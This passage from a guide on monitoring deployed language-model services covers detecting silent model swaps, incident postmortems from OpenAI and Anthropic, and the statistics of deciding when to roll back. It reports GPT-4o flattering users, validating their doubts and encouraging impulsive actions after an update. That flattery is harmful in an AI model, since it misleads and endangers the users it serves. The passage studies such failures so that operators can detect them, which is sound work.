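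A customer can still request a dated version where one exists, log the version name returned with every response, and run its own fixed prompts every day. If the service doesn't return log probabilities, the customer can use the method in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), which searches for very short prompts after which two tokens are almost equally likely to come next. At the lowest sampling temperature, both tokens appear across repeated attempts, and even a slight change to the model usually makes one of them disappear.

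One study followed 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One change matched a changelog entry from the hosting company Together AI, which had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. This match is weak evidence about the other seven changes, but it shows that the study's method can detect a real substitution. A customer who finds such a change still has to measure whether refusals or harmful outputs changed with it.

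### Three incidents

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI released the update over two days, starting on Thursday 24 April 2025. By Sunday, OpenAI could see the problem from user feedback and internal signals. It edited the system prompt late that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

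Before the release, OpenAI's offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discouraged it. The company released the update because of the users' positive response and later called this the wrong decision.

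The refusal and harmful-output rates on the invented dashboard might both have missed the flattery. Flattery isn't a refusal, and it counts as a harmful output only if the policy lists it and the judge checks for it. User ratings were misleading too. OpenAI had added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data to the training signals, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so the ratings could improve as the behaviour got worse. OpenAI now says it will block releases over such problems even when the measurements look good.

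Anthropic's two incidents affected the quality of answers and code. Its postmortems don't report a rise in harmful outputs or a change in refusals, but the same kinds of fault could change a safety metric.

The company's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping infrastructure bugs. The first began on 5 August 2025, when the service started sending 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the share, which peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. The other two bugs began on 25 August. A faulty configuration inserted stray characters, such as Thai or Chinese ones in English answers, and a separate change exposed a compiler bug that made some models choose the wrong tokens.

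Users complained, but their reports seemed inconsistent because the bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms. Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users hadn't reported. Chauvin and colleagues cite the case as an example of a fault that went undetected for weeks.

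An overall rate would have helped little in the early weeks. If 0.8% of the invented service's traffic went to faulty servers and the refusal rate there rose from 2% to 20%, the daily total of refusals would increase by about 14, or one standard deviation. Splitting the same data by server type would show about 16 refusals in 80 turns on the faulty servers, instead of one or two. An operator can make this comparison only if the log records which server produced each response.

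*An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic's April 2026 postmortem, traces complaints about its coding assistant to three changes in the product around the model. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning. The second contained a bug that repeatedly discarded earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The third added an instruction to keep answers short. User reports were hard to distinguish from ordinary variation at first, and neither Anthropic's evaluations nor its own use of the product initially reproduced the problems. Fixed single-turn prompts would have missed the bug because it appeared only in sessions resumed after an idle period.

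| Change | Start | Repair | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: sycophantic update | 24 April 2025 | 29 April | 5 |
| Claude: requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September; complete on Anthropic's own platforms by 16 September | 30 to 42 |
| Claude: stray characters | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5: wrong tokens | 25 August 2025 | 4 September | 10 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April | 34 |
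| Claude Code: discarded reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Claude Code: instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

The GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days and changed the character of ordinary answers, which probably made it easier to notice. The faults that lasted longest either affected few requests at first or looked like ordinary variation. All these accounts come from the companies and describe problems that became public, so they can't show how many similar faults went unnoticed.

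### Label more, investigate or roll back

How the operator should respond depends on the strength of the evidence and the cost of waiting:

| Evidence | Waiting costs little | Waiting costs a lot |
|---|---|---|
| An alarm, not yet checked | Label more turns | Label more turns the same day and pause further updates |
| A confirmed change with an unknown cause | Go through the five checks | Do the same, and meanwhile restrict the affected feature or reverse the latest easily reversible change |
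| A confirmed change traced to an update | Fix it in the next release | Roll back |

The comparison can be made explicit. Let $p$ be the probability that an update caused a real increase in harm, $H$ the number of extra harmful turns a day if it did, and $T$ the number of days needed to collect more evidence. Let $K$ be the cost of a needless rollback, expressed as the number of harmful turns the operator considers equally bad. Rolling back immediately is better than waiting if

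$$pHT>(1-p)K, \qquad\text{or}\qquad p>\frac{K}{K+HT}.$$

Suppose the invented service updates its model, and over the next three days the sample contains 12 harmful turns instead of the usual 6. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the judge is perfect, the turns are independent, and the update has either doubled the harmful-output rate or left it alone. A count of 12 is then $2^{12}e^{-6}\approx10$ times as likely if the rate has doubled. If the operator thought beforehand that 5% of updates double the rate, the probability that this one did is now about 35%.

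The service handles 10 million turns a day, so a doubling means 2,000 extra harmful turns daily. The operator considers a needless rollback as bad as 5,000 harmful turns. The operator can label another 40,000 turns from those three days' logs in half a day, during which a real doubling would cause 1,000 extra harmful turns. An immediate rollback would therefore make sense only if $p$ were above 83%. Since $p$ is 35%, the operator should label more turns first.

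Suppose 15 of the newly labeled turns are harmful, where the old rate would give about 8 and a doubled rate about 16. The probability that the rate has doubled then rises to about 85%. Further evidence would now have to come from new traffic, say over four days, which lowers the threshold for a rollback to 38%. Since 85% is above that threshold, the operator should roll back.

Whether to roll back also depends on the kind of harm. If each harmful response were ten times as serious, $K$ would be 500, and the threshold for acting before the extra labelling would be 33%. The first 12 cases would then justify a rollback. A single confirmed response with usable instructions for a weapon may justify a rollback without any statistics.

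Labeling more turns from the same days can't show whether a rise is lasting or just a burst. If one account produced most of the 27 harmful turns, the calculation above greatly overstates the evidence, and blocking that account would probably do more good than changing the model.

The jump to 265 refusals calls for a different response. It is more than four standard deviations on the first day, so the change is almost certainly real. It means about 65,000 extra refusals a day across the service, which is a nuisance for many people and could be serious for someone with an urgent medical question. But if users have begun to ask more sensitive questions, a rollback would not help. A fixed-prompt test can show within hours whether the served model has become stricter. If it has, and the cause is yesterday's edit to the system prompt, the operator can reverse the edit the same day.

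A rollback may also remove a recent safety fix, so the operator should first check what else the update contained. It is better to set the thresholds and practise the rollback before an alarm, when nobody is trying to defend a launch.

After a rollback, the operator should check that it worked. In 50,000 turns from the restored version, the old harmful-output rate would give about 10 harmful turns and the doubled rate about 20. If the count stays near 20, the update probably wasn't the cause, and the operator should re-examine the request mix and the flagged turns.
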